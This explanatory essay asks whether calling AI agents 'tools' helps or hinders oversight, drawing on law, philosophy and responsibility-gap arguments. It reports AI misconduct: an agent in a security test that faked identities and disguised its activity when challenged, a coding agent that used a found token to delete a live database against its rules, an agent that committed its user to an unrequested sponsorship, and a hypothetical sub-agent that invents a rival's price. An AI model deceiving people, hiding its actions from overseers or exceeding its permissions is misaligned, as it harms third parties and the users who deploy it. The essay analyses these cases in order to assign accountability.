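# Does calling AI a mere tool weaken or strengthen oversight of AI agents?

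## What calling an AI system a tool claims

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions without a person approving each one. A user might ask an agent to fix a bug in a program or find cheaper parts for a factory, and it works out how. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents that run indefinitely instead of stopping when a task ends, and that decide across many sessions how and when to act.

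People disagree about whether to call such systems tools or agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari said in a television interview that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) quotes Harari and disagrees, arguing that AI is an advanced tool that should stay firmly under human control. The choice of word matters for oversight because each word suggests who has to watch the system and who has to answer for the harm it does.

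The tool view is the position that people should describe AI systems, and the law should treat them, only as instruments of whoever makes or uses them. Its critics and defenders are often addressing different claims, partly because "AI is a tool" can mean at least three things.

### Three claims in one sentence

Calling an AI system a tool can be a way of describing it as having no agency of its own. Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention, and monitor and reflect on its own conduct, which machines cannot currently do.

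Calling an AI system a tool can also express a rule that whatever the system does counts as the act of some person or company. The economist John Quiggin argued this way in *We don't need to panic about AI* (2026), after an AI agent breached the computer security of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. He compared the breach to telephone outages that left many Australians unable to reach the emergency number. People blamed the telephone companies for those outages, not the computers.

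Calling an AI system a tool can also express a design goal, which is to build only systems that stay under direct human direction. *Tool AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the online forum LessWrong, credits the term "tool AI" to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plots a route and leaves the driving to the user. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, gives a looser version in *Engineering the future*, part of Keep the Future Human. He says people should stay central to what the system does and keep the important decisions. Where the system does act alone, its makers should guarantee limits on its scope. A guarantee here means a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number. A bot that bids in auctions can qualify as a tool because it is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre adds that a tool is not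 necessarily safe, and gives the chainsaw as an example.

A person can accept any of these claims without the others, and existing texts show most of the combinations. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* defines artificial intelligence as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", but forbids anyone who developed, modified or used such a system to argue in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The legislators imposed this attribution rule while accepting much of Harari's description of AI. Trent (2026) takes the same position on office work in *Don't Blame the Bot*. Programmers gave older software both a goal and a method, whereas agents often receive only the goal, and the people who deployed them still have to answer for the result.

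In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI should be designed as a tool, but they reject the claim that present systems are mere tools. They cite experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals that no operator had specified. They propose an alternative, "Scientist AI", that would explain observations and estimate probabilities instead of acting in the world.

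In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a model law on automated contracting as a template for national legislation. This law has the reverse combination, since it contains the tool description and the attribution rule but no design goal. Its official guide describes automated systems as "tools with no independent will or legal personality", and the drafters avoided the word "autonomous" so as not to suggest otherwise. Yet the law covers systems that can act without any human review, and it imposes no duty to oversee them.

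Accepting the description while rejecting the attribution rule is less common, but it is coherent. A corporation has no mind in the ordinary sense, yet it owns property, signs contracts and faces lawsuits in its own name. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, uses the distinction between legal and moral agency to allow for a similar status for AI. A legislature could therefore believe that an AI system has no intentions and still treat some acts as the system's own. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, propose a similar "qualified legal personhood" for future systems that are deeply embedded in social life, without implying that these systems have moral status equal to a human's.

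The design goal also does not settle who is liable. In the Future of Life Institute's May 2026 podcast *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre asks for liability in addition to human control.

### Three senses of "agent"

The opposite term, "agent," is also ambiguous. Engineers, lawyers and moral philosophers define it differently, so an AI system can be an agent in the engineering sense without being one in the legal or moral sense.

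In the engineering sense an agent is a system that plans and acts toward a goal without step-by-step human control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that this definition requires neither legal personhood nor legal authority to act. It also admits of degrees. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, break agency into seven capacities:

- representing the environment, one's own state and the available behaviours
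- having goals and directing resources toward them
- assigning expected value to the available behaviours
- selecting and starting a behaviour
- planning sequences of actions and monitoring oneself
- learning from the gap between expectation and outcome
- doing all of this more or less without outside control

A sponge larva looking for a place to anchor has a little of this, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Current AI agents have much more, though people still set most of their final goals and let the agents choose the sub-goals and plans.

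A legal agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, the principal, under the principal's control and with power to bind them. An estate agent who sells a house for its owner is the usual example. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that software differs from a human agent because it does not agree to the principal's control. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that an AI agent has a developer, a third party with no counterpart in an ordinary agency relationship.

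In the moral sense, which is the most demanding, an agent acts for reasons and can deserve blame. Fourie traces the modern discussion to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for whom an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the agent "Why?" and expect a reason. AI researchers usually mean something weaker. Facal (2026) observes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that they often describe agents without assuming subjectivity or robust moral responsibility.

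Distinguishing these senses resolves some of the disagreement between Harari and Margaryan. Harari describes a technology that makes decisions and produces new ideas, which is roughly the engineering sense. Margaryan denies that machines have intentions or reflect on themselves, which is closer to the moral sense. Both could be right. But part of the disagreement is substantive, because Margaryan's list includes "forethought" and Chai and Railton's includes planning. If forethought only means working out a sequence of steps before taking them, current agents have it, and that part of Margaryan's description looks wrong. Anyone who means something richer by the word needs to define it.

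The legal scholar Eliza Mik raises a related objection to Noam Kolt's article *Governing AI Agents*, which treats AI agents as actors and not tools. Writing in Jotwell, an online journal of reviews, she asks when a tool becomes an actor and whether autonomy is a matter of degree. Chai and Railton hold that it is. If they are right, engineering provides no natural border between tools and actors, and lawmakers who want different rules for each will have to decide where to draw it.

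### Accountability, liability and oversight

Accountability is the obligation to explain an outcome and bear consequences for it. Liability is narrower, covering only a legal duty to pay for harm or exposure to a penalty for it. A company can pay a settlement without explaining what happened, and a manager can lose a job over a failure without owing anyone money.

Attribution usually comes before liability and compensation, but a victim who establishes it may still get neither. UNCITRAL's guide describes attribution as finding the person "behind" an output, ordinarily a preliminary step to applying a country's liability rules. The California rule, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and which the law firm Baker Botts describes as narrow, also leaves liability open. It removes one defence, but defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or point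 to someone else's fault.

Oversight means setting limits before an agent acts, watching and stopping it while it acts, and afterwards tracing and correcting what it did. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws nearly the same division and calls the stages anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous. Its example of anticipatory oversight is a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can intervene in the half-second available, but a person can set the braking thresholds in advance and revise them later. A weekly audit of logs is asynchronous because it changes future decisions but not past ones. A review is synchronous if the reviewer can still change the outcome, so checking a batch of decisions before their release counts as synchronous, however slow the check.

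Different people oversee AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-written report on one patient, from the work of developers, who monitor and adjust the system over longer periods.

Baum and Laux also separate two positions that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to blur. The person can be a gate, so that nothing happens until they agree, or a switch, so that the process runs unless they stop it. Whether a gate is safer in practice depends on what the person can see and do. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval becomes largely a formality unless the reviewer has good enough evidence, enough time to weigh it, and both the authority and the practical means to change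 the result. The stage at which the person is consulted matters too. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single command, and a user consulted after an irreversible act has been notified but has no control.

### What changes when a task runs for days

The user of an ordinary chatbot reads each answer before acting on it, and so can stop nearly any effect the system might have on the world, although no one designed it that way. An agent that works for three weeks and sends hundreds of messages acts without this check, which is why people buy it. Chai and Railton compare such an agent to a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn. They note that the same freedom reduces human control.

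Oversight then depends more on the limits that people set in advance. Baum and Laux suggest that the speed, opacity and scale of agents may prevent people from overseeing them by reacting to events, while advance limits remain workable. This seems right, but whoever writes the limits has to foresee what could go wrong, and a three-week task could easily go wrong in ways they didn't foresee. People can revise the limits during the task only if somebody is looking at what the agent has done so far.

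Sub-agents add a further difficulty. An agent with a large task can start other agents and give each a piece of the work. These agents then receive the user's instructions only through a brief that another system wrote, which the user may never see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists what can stay hidden in delegated work, including the contractor's competence, its private actions and any context copied along the way. The remedies it lists include identity checks, a bounded brief, a budget and a record of where information came from.

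### The purchasing-agent case

A hypothetical case illustrates these distinctions. An employee at a manufacturer tells an AI purchasing agent to cut the cost of parts over the next three weeks. The agent starts several sub-agents that each negotiate with a few suppliers by email. On day 12, one sub-agent falsely tells a supplier that a rival has quoted a lower price. The supplier lowers its own price to keep the order and loses $6,000 on the sale. Nobody told the system to lie, and nobody at the manufacturer read the email before it went out.

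| Party | Who it is | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The AI company that trained the underlying model | The model's general behaviour, including any tendency to deceive in pursuit of a goal |
| Maker of the agent product | The software firm that built the purchasing agent on that model | How the agent starts and briefs sub-agents, and what the logs record |
| Deployer | The manufacturer | The agent's access to email and money, and the company's own limits on its use |
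| User | The employee | The instruction and the deadline |
| Injured party | The supplier | Nothing about the agent |

The lie, a made-up quote, is plausible because an AI model has reportedly attempted more serious deception. Fourie cites a disclosure by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute about a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, a then-unreleased Anthropic model. To reach its goal, the model created fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless.

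The sub-agent is plainly an agent in the engineering sense. It is not a legal agent, because it is not a legal person and never consented to anything, and few people would call it a moral agent. Where a country has enacted UNCITRAL's attribution rule, the rule easily fits this case. It covers negotiations and, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, and here they point to the manufacturer. The rule applies even though the manufacturer did not know about the message or expect it. But it does not decide whether the manufacturer owes the 6,000 dollars, and it does not affect any claim the manufacturer might have against the maker of the agent product.

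Before the agent started, the manufacturer could have required a supporting document for every mention of a rival's price. During the three weeks, someone could have read a sample of outgoing messages, or the product could have held back any that cited a competing quote. Afterwards, a log might connect the message to the sub-agent, the brief it received and the employee's original instruction. The supplier has no access to that log and may never learn that the lower quote did not exist.

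## Why some insist that AI is a tool

People who insist on the word "tool" usually care less about what the machine is than about who answers for the harm it does. In the purchasing-agent case, they would ask who let a system send emails about rivals' prices that nobody read. They would not ask why the sub-agent lied. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Only persons can answer for acts, and "persons" here includes companies.
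- People choose an agent's goals, its access to other systems and the limits on what it may do.
- Talk of machines that "decide" or "go rogue" draws attention away from those choices.
- So people should stop talking that way.

Someone can believe all of this and still think that AI agents are clever and hard to predict.

### Only persons can answer for acts

Answering for an act means explaining it, paying for it or taking the punishment. An AI agent can write something that reads like an explanation, but it has no money of its own to compensate anyone. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April 2026 and then wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated.

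In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) defend the premise by separating two meanings of "autonomous". Computer scientists call a system autonomous if it carries out operations without a prompt at each step. Philosophers who follow Kant use the word for a rational being that can act on principles it has reflected on and endorsed. Medsker and Virmani hold that no current AI system is autonomous in the second sense, and that people who confuse the two meanings make a category mistake, like asking whether one number is heavier than another.

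Companies complicate this premise, since they can be held responsible in court without reflecting on principles in Kant's sense. The premise therefore describes who can be held responsible under present law. A legislature could change the law, though critics object that owners would use artificial persons to escape liability.

### People choose the goals, the access and the limits

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson stated this premise early and bluntly in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010). By "slaves" she meant servants that people own. She argued that people determine what robots do, either directly or by deciding how the robots learn, and that describing robots as persons leads people to misplace responsibility. Her point about learning matters for modern agents because nobody writes out their behaviour line by line.

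Brinsa divides the choices among three groups. Developers write the system's standing instructions and decide whether it asks for confirmation before acting. Deployers give it passwords and data and set its spending limits. Users make the immediate request. In Brinsa's example, an employee asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer's complaint. The company has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the software's maker has set it to send emails without asking. If the agent discloses private information, the disclosure can't be traced to a single instruction, but people made every choice that allowed it.

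The PocketOS deletion fits this view fairly well. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a problem with its login details. In an unrelated file, it found an access token, a kind of password, for PocketOS's cloud provider. It used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The backups were stored close enough to the database that they were deleted too. This took about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but it had also left a token that could delete live data where the agent could find it, and the cloud platform required no second confirmation.

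Still, choosing the conditions in which an agent acts is different from choosing the act, and Medsker and Virmani tend to treat the two as the same. They write that a machine's apparent decision is always the product of objectives and constraints that people chose, but also that an agent's actions emerge in ways no individual fully controls. Both claims can be true, since people at PocketOS and its suppliers chose the conditions but none of them chose to delete the database. The first claim therefore supports a duty to choose the conditions carefully, but it doesn't show that any human decided on the deletion, which matters wherever a legal question depends on what somebody intended.

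### Talk of machines that "decide"

Medsker and Virmani call "autonomous behavior" a "terminal explanation" because the phrase seems to explain a failure without identifying anyone responsible, so people stop asking. They add that companies that market a system as autonomous often rely on data annotators, content moderators and junior operators to correct its work, and that customers rarely see this labour.

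Margaryan also objects to describing AI as a "collaborator". Writers who use the term mean to keep humans involved, but Margaryan argues that they treat people and machines as the same kind of thing, whereas collaboration needs partners with a comparable capacity for intention and responsibility. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, Margaryan adds that when people speak of agency passing from individuals to machines, it really passes to whoever designs and controls the machines.

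Legal scholars had much of this debate about robots a decade earlier. Ryan Calo argued in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) that robots blur the line between a person and an instrument. People respond to them socially, and robots can do things their makers did not anticipate, so there might be victims without a perpetrator. Jack Balkin replied in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) that the real problem is how to divide rights and responsibilities among people when a machine causes harm. He later described a "homunculus fallacy", the belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside the program.

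Neither scholar attributes intentions to robots, but only Balkin fits easily among the defenders of the tool view. Calo's worry that there could be victims without a perpetrator is closer to what its critics say. Balkin also observed that people treat a robot as a person for some purposes and as an object for others, often opportunistically. A company can do the same if it advertises its software as a digital colleague, announces after an accident that the colleague escaped, and then tells the court that it only sold software.

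Even if all three premises are true, it doesn't quite follow that people should give up words like "decided". An engineer who writes "the agent decided to use the token" usefully records that the agent could have reported the login problem and did something else. The engineer can still ask who left the token there. The defenders need to block only the inference from "the agent decided" to "so we are not responsible".

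### Ferguson's remarks in Austin

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer-protection law, rejects the idea that AI agents "break loose" or have "wills and desires of their own". At a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on 25 September 2026, an interviewer brought up an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health portal. In his answer, quoted in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026), Ferguson said he would resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" as long as he was chairman. He said AI companies had often announced that systems had escaped their control, but the audit trails showed that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it".

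Ferguson did leave some room for the other word. He said that "agentic AI" can be a useful way to describe a new tool.

The remarks created no rule. The FTC can already act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches, and Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, reports that Ferguson also suggested it might apply that authority to AI developers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, expects that even without a rule, companies will want logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the software enforced if the FTC treats audit trails as the true account of what happened. The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, despite the companies' own accounts of escaped agents.

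It is unclear how far the audit trails support Ferguson, because the remarks that Bolt quotes do not say which ones he meant. "Instructed" can also cover very different cases. The man in the joke asks for the hack and gets it, whereas nobody at PocketOS asked for the deletion and the written rules forbade it. Both logs would contain an instruction, because an agent always has one. An instruction in the log therefore proves little until somebody compares it with what the agent did.

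*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case that falls between these. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. A log of his instruction would show that he told the agent to arrange access to the event and did not tell it to buy a sponsorship.

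Ferguson's approach works best where a person checks the output before it has any effect. Yao recounts *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. The court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers. They were easy to blame because they could have looked the cases up. Heyneman, however, was asleep while his agent negotiated, so he could not check its output first.

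### What AB 316 bans

California has come close to putting this argument into law. AB 316 bars defendants from defending a lawsuit by claiming that an AI caused the harm autonomously, though companies can still call their products autonomous in any other context.

Yao describes the banned argument as a "standalone defense". If one of PocketOS's customers lost its booking records and sued in California, PocketOS could not defend itself solely by saying that the agent deleted the database on its own. It could still argue that the customer's losses had another cause, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the cloud provider was at fault for not asking for confirmation.

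Defendants could use the foreseeability argument to bring back much of the excuse that AB 316 bans. A defendant who wants to show that a harm was unforeseeable will probably point out that the agent took an odd route that no one had suggested, which is also the evidence for saying that it acted autonomously. Much then depends on how broadly a court frames the question. PocketOS perhaps could not have foreseen that this agent would find this token in this file, but it could almost certainly have foreseen that a coding agent might delete something important if it had the means to. Yao notes that some scholars favour the broader framing, arguing that failures of this general kind are foreseeable even when particular ones are not. AB 316 has real force if courts adopt that framing, but under the narrow one it does little more than stop defendants from making the excuse explicitly.

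Yao adds that foreseeability in the broad sense can establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but not how to divide the fault among several parties. AB 316 doesn't divide it either. The statute denies the same defense to developers, modifiers and users, but they can still dispute how much of the fault each of them bears.

### The neutral-tool excuse

The strongest objection to the tool view is that people ordinarily hold a tool's user responsible for harm, rather than its maker. If a burglar breaks a window with a hammer, the householder does not sue the hammer's manufacturer. Ferguson used the same image in Austin, saying, "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." A company that sells AI agents could accept this reasoning and tell victims to hold its customers responsible.

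Ferguson himself had used the idea to defend Rytr, which sold an AI writing service with a feature that could generate consumer reviews, including fake ones. In September 2024 the FTC imposed a consent order, a settlement that the agency can enforce, on the company under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented with his colleague Melissa Holyoak. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he argued that an unfairness claim requires proof of substantial injury that people could not avoid, and that the agency was overreaching by punishing a developer because other people could use a general-purpose tool to deceive. He also warned that such cases would discourage innovation.

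The FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, set the order aside in December 2025. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the agency reasoned that the original complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive marketing itself, that its product was inherently deceptive, or that the company knew or had reason to know that users would break the law with it. The agency concluded that the complaint did not support a violation of Section 5, and that keeping the order would burden AI innovation without benefiting the public.

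Ferguson relied on much the same picture of AI in both episodes, although it favoured a company that made an AI product in 2024 and counted against companies whose agents had done damage in Austin. These positions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because in Austin he may have had in mind companies that both made the agents and ran them. But many agents reach the public through a chain of businesses, and calling such an agent a tool doesn't identify who was using it.

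People who heard or read the Austin remarks disagree about which parties the remarks hold responsible. Bolt takes them to cover the humans who "designed, instructed, and deployed" the tools. Hennis writes that Reuters read them as aimed at developers who instruct agents, but thinks their logic applies to whoever gave the instruction, which inside a company is often its own staff. Other members of the administration would hold AI's creators liable, a rule that manufacturers of ordinary tools such as hammers would not welcome. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate".

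The law holds toolmakers liable for some defects, such as a faulty guard on a chainsaw. Hennis explains that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and the providers of AI systems as manufacturers, who must pay for certain harms from a defective product even if nobody proves they were at fault. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Yao finds that in the public debate, some people call AI "merely a tool" and blame only the user, while others call it a product and blame only the company. Most tools are products, so calling AI a tool is compatible with either conclusion.

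### Knowledge, control and conduct

Defenders of the tool view can reply that the label is meant only to rule out holding the machine liable, leaving ordinary law to decide who else is. Brinsa reads Ferguson this way, and concludes that he judges liability by "direction, knowledge, control and conduct". In the Rytr dissent, Ferguson accepted that a company can be liable for a product with both lawful and unlawful uses if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it unlawfully. In the same document he supported the FTC's case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. Both companies sold AI tools, but Ferguson would have penalised only DoNotPay, because of what it told its customers.

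This reply seems right, but if so, the word "tool" matters less than its defenders suggest. A lawyer who calls the system an agent can ask the same questions about knowledge, control and conduct, and should get the same answers.

The test in the Rytr dissent also may not fit some harms caused by agents, because it assumes that someone used a neutral product to cheat. The maker can blame that person, and the only question is whether it should have foreseen the misuse. Heyneman did not misuse his agent, and PocketOS wasn't trying to harm its customers. When an honest user gives an ordinary instruction and the agent chooses a harmful way to carry it out, there may be no misuse to blame. The useful questions are then whether the product was defective and whether the maker took reasonable care.

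Yao calls a system a "pure tool" if a person controls it step by step, as with a calculator or a search engine. When the person sets the objective and the system works out the steps, Yao treats the arrangement as a kind of joint planning, but denies that current AI systems have shared intentions or real commitments. One can therefore agree with Margaryan about what machines lack and still think that "tool" is the wrong legal category for an agent that plans.

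Legislators can also decide that careful conduct should be no defence. Stanciuc describes two proposals in Congress that differ on this. Under a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a developer that did not reasonably restrict its models' ability to hack would be liable. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Seeing AI as a tool gives no reason to prefer one proposal to the other.

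### Who wielded the purchasing agent?

Ferguson would presumably start with the log and trace the invented quote back to the employee's instruction. Although nothing "broke loose", nobody told the system to lie. By the hammer analogy, the manufacturer looks responsible because its employee started the agent and the manufacturer kept the savings.

The firm that built the agent product might then argue that it sells a neutral tool, that most customers bargain honestly with it, and that the manufacturer could have required a document to support every price claim. The Rytr test seems to help the firm, because the manufacturer had no plan to deceive anyone, so the firm had no dishonest customer to know about. But for the same reason, the firm cannot blame the lie on misuse and has to defend the product itself.

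Whether it can do so depends on facts that calling the agent a tool doesn't establish. If the firm shipped the product after its own tests showed sub-agents inventing quotes, its position is weak. If it also told customers that the agent never misrepresents prices, its conduct starts to resemble DoNotPay's. The manufacturer's position gets worse if another supplier had already complained, or if the manufacturer had switched off a review step that the firm recommended. The model's developer is less directly involved, but it might have known that the model tends to deceive when given a target.

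The employee probably has the best defence, because they gave an ordinary instruction and never saw the briefs. That would change if the instruction had been to get the price down by any means. Defenders of the tool view should care about this, because an employer looking for a human to blame may find it convenient to choose the most junior one. Medsker and Virmani warn that the workers who keep supposedly autonomous systems working can be exposed to liability.

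If the supplier sued in California, AB 316 would bar all the defendants from using the defense that the sub-agent made up the quote by itself. They could still blame one another, and each could argue that the lie was unforeseeable. That argument looks weak on the broad framing, since lying about a rival's price is an old bargaining trick that anyone who automates negotiation should expect. The European directive would not help the supplier, which is a business that lost $6,000 on a sale. As Hennis describes it, the directive compensates people for injury, damage to their property and the loss of data that they do not use for work.

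All of this assumes the supplier sues, but it has no reason to sue while it still believes the rival's quote was real.

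## Whether autonomous systems leave harms that nobody answers for

Suppose the supplier in the purchasing-agent case discovers that its rival never made the lower offer, and wants to know who lied. The employee gave an ordinary instruction. The manufacturer's managers never saw the email, and the engineers who built the agent had never heard of the supplier. If they all took reasonable care, the supplier may have nobody it can fairly blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for blame.

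Such gaps would be awkward for the tool view, whose defenders hold that some person or company always answers for what a machine does.

### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gave the argument its standard form. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
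2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns while it works cannot predict or control what it does in a given situation.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

Matthias argues that the maker of an ordinary device transfers control to the operator through the manual, which explains what the device will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Nobody can write a manual that explains what a machine will do if the machine keeps changing. In one example, the elevators in an office tower learn from the traffic in the building, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply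 that the elevators had changed their own settings since it installed them, so it could neither predict nor prevent the delay. Matthias adds that errors aren't evidence of a defect in a system that learns by trial and error, because such a system has to make them.

An AI agent doesn't have to learn in this sense, since its underlying model may stay the same throughout a task. But it keeps collecting emails, notes and results that affect what it does next, so its makers are in much the same position as the elevator company.

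Matthias hardly argues for the claim that the machine cannot be responsible. Robert Sparrow relied on it more heavily in a 2007 article on autonomous weapons. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon summarise him as arguing that such a weapon is competent enough to excuse its developers and commanders but not to bear responsibility itself. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons is wrong, because a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it. In his view, an army that kills without accepting responsibility treats its enemies "like vermin".

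Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, replies that the usual rules of just conduct in war concern what armies do. Armies must spare civilians, keep unintended harm in proportion and use the least harmful means, and they can do all this whether or not anyone is to blame for a particular death. They can also show respect for the dead in other ways, such as putting up monuments. The point about the rules seems right, but a family can't learn from a monument why their son died, and Sparrow is partly demanding that kind of answer.

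### Kinds of gap

People want several things when they ask who is responsible, and they can get some without the others. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps. The last column applies them to the purchasing agent.

| Gap | What is missing | Example in the article | Purchasing-agent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | A crash that no individual could predict or prevent | Nobody chose the lie or expected that email |
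| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | A doctor who can't explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient | The employee can't tell the supplier why the email mentioned a rival |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's AI | None, unless the buyer is a public body |
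| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Managers who look only at the technical benefits | The managers who gave the agent email access thought only about savings |

A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. A good log would let the manufacturer explain where the false quote came from, but it wouldn't make anyone culpable for it. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, makes this point about explainable AI and objects to treating the four gaps as parts of one phenomenon. The gap in active responsibility differs from the others because it exists before anyone suffers harm. That makes it the most useful of the four for oversight, since a company can still address it.

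John Danaher described a further problem in 2016, which he called the retribution gap. It arises when people want to punish someone for a serious harm, but there is no appropriate person to punish. According to Königs, Danaher feared that this would damage trust in the legal system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn that people may punish a scapegoat instead.

Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome when every option does some wrong. That argument hardly applies to the manufacturer's case, because its agent could simply have told the truth.

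### What a long task does to foresight and control

Defences under AB 316 may depend on the difference between foreseeing a particular act and foreseeing that kind of act. The same difference affects Matthias's argument. As a task gets longer, particular acts become harder to predict, while some kinds of harm become close to certain.

Suppose each of the purchasing agent's emails has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a made-up price. If the agent sends 500 emails, the chance of at least one made-up price is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. If it sends 3,000, the chance is about 95 per cent. Nobody can predict which supplier will be deceived, but a company whose agent sends 3,000 emails should expect to deceive at least one.

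Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind in a footnote. He writes that knowing 97 per cent of elevators run close to their best performance does not rule out errors, so it doesn't help to settle who is responsible. That may be true for one executive's missed meeting, but someone deciding whether to switch a system on mainly needs to know how often it goes wrong and how badly.

Long tasks reduce control. Matthias observed that an autonomous agent acts outside its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may learn of a fault only much later. The purchasing agent lied on day 12 of a three-week task, and the manufacturer might not look at the results until day 21.

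Sub-agents reduce the employee's control over the final message even further. If the employee writes "bargain hard but fairly", the main agent might tell a sub-agent only to "bargain hard", leaving the employee with almost no control over what the supplier reads. The manufacturer and the maker of the product still have some control, since they decide whether every brief to a sub-agent must repeat the company's rules, how many layers of sub-agents to allow and when a person looks at the work.

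Matthias says that human supervision of some machines is impossible "either in principle or for economic reasons". These are very different excuses. Radio signals can take 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a hole in time. The manufacturer, however, could have paid someone to read its emails but chose to save the money. Matthias also argues that society can't do without learning machines. That is plausible for planetary exploration, but companies bought parts without them for a long time.

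### When deploying the system is the fault

Königs imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle that she can't control or precisely predict once it sets off. She makes no effort to identify the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. Königs thinks she is plainly to blame, even though she could not have foreseen what the vehicle did. He concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only where nobody acted carelessly or maliciously, and he challenges those who believe in gaps to say which cases are left.

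A system's unpredictability can therefore be a reason to blame the person who deploys it. Even Matthias allows that an elevator company might be at fault for selling its product without advertising the dangers. Deployment seems to be a fault when the deployer knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, that the system might cause a certain kind of harm, and skipped a precaution worth taking. It can also be a fault when no precaution would help and the remaining risk is too high for the benefit.

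On this test the manufacturer looks careless, because requiring evidence for price claims would have taken very little effort. Matthias describes a different case, a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it err on the side of reporting cancer, because a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm. A false alarm causes a healthy patient real distress and expense. But if the clinic knew the program's limits and had no better way to test patients, using it was reasonable and the false alarm is probably nobody's fault.

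Careless deployment is also a lesser fault than lying, because a manager who ran too few checks is negligent but not dishonest. According to Königs, Danaher holds that negligence alone doesn't justify retributive blame. If Danaher is right, the manufacturer could deserve criticism for its carelessness while nobody deserves punishment for the lie. Königs's argument does not remove that part of the retribution gap.

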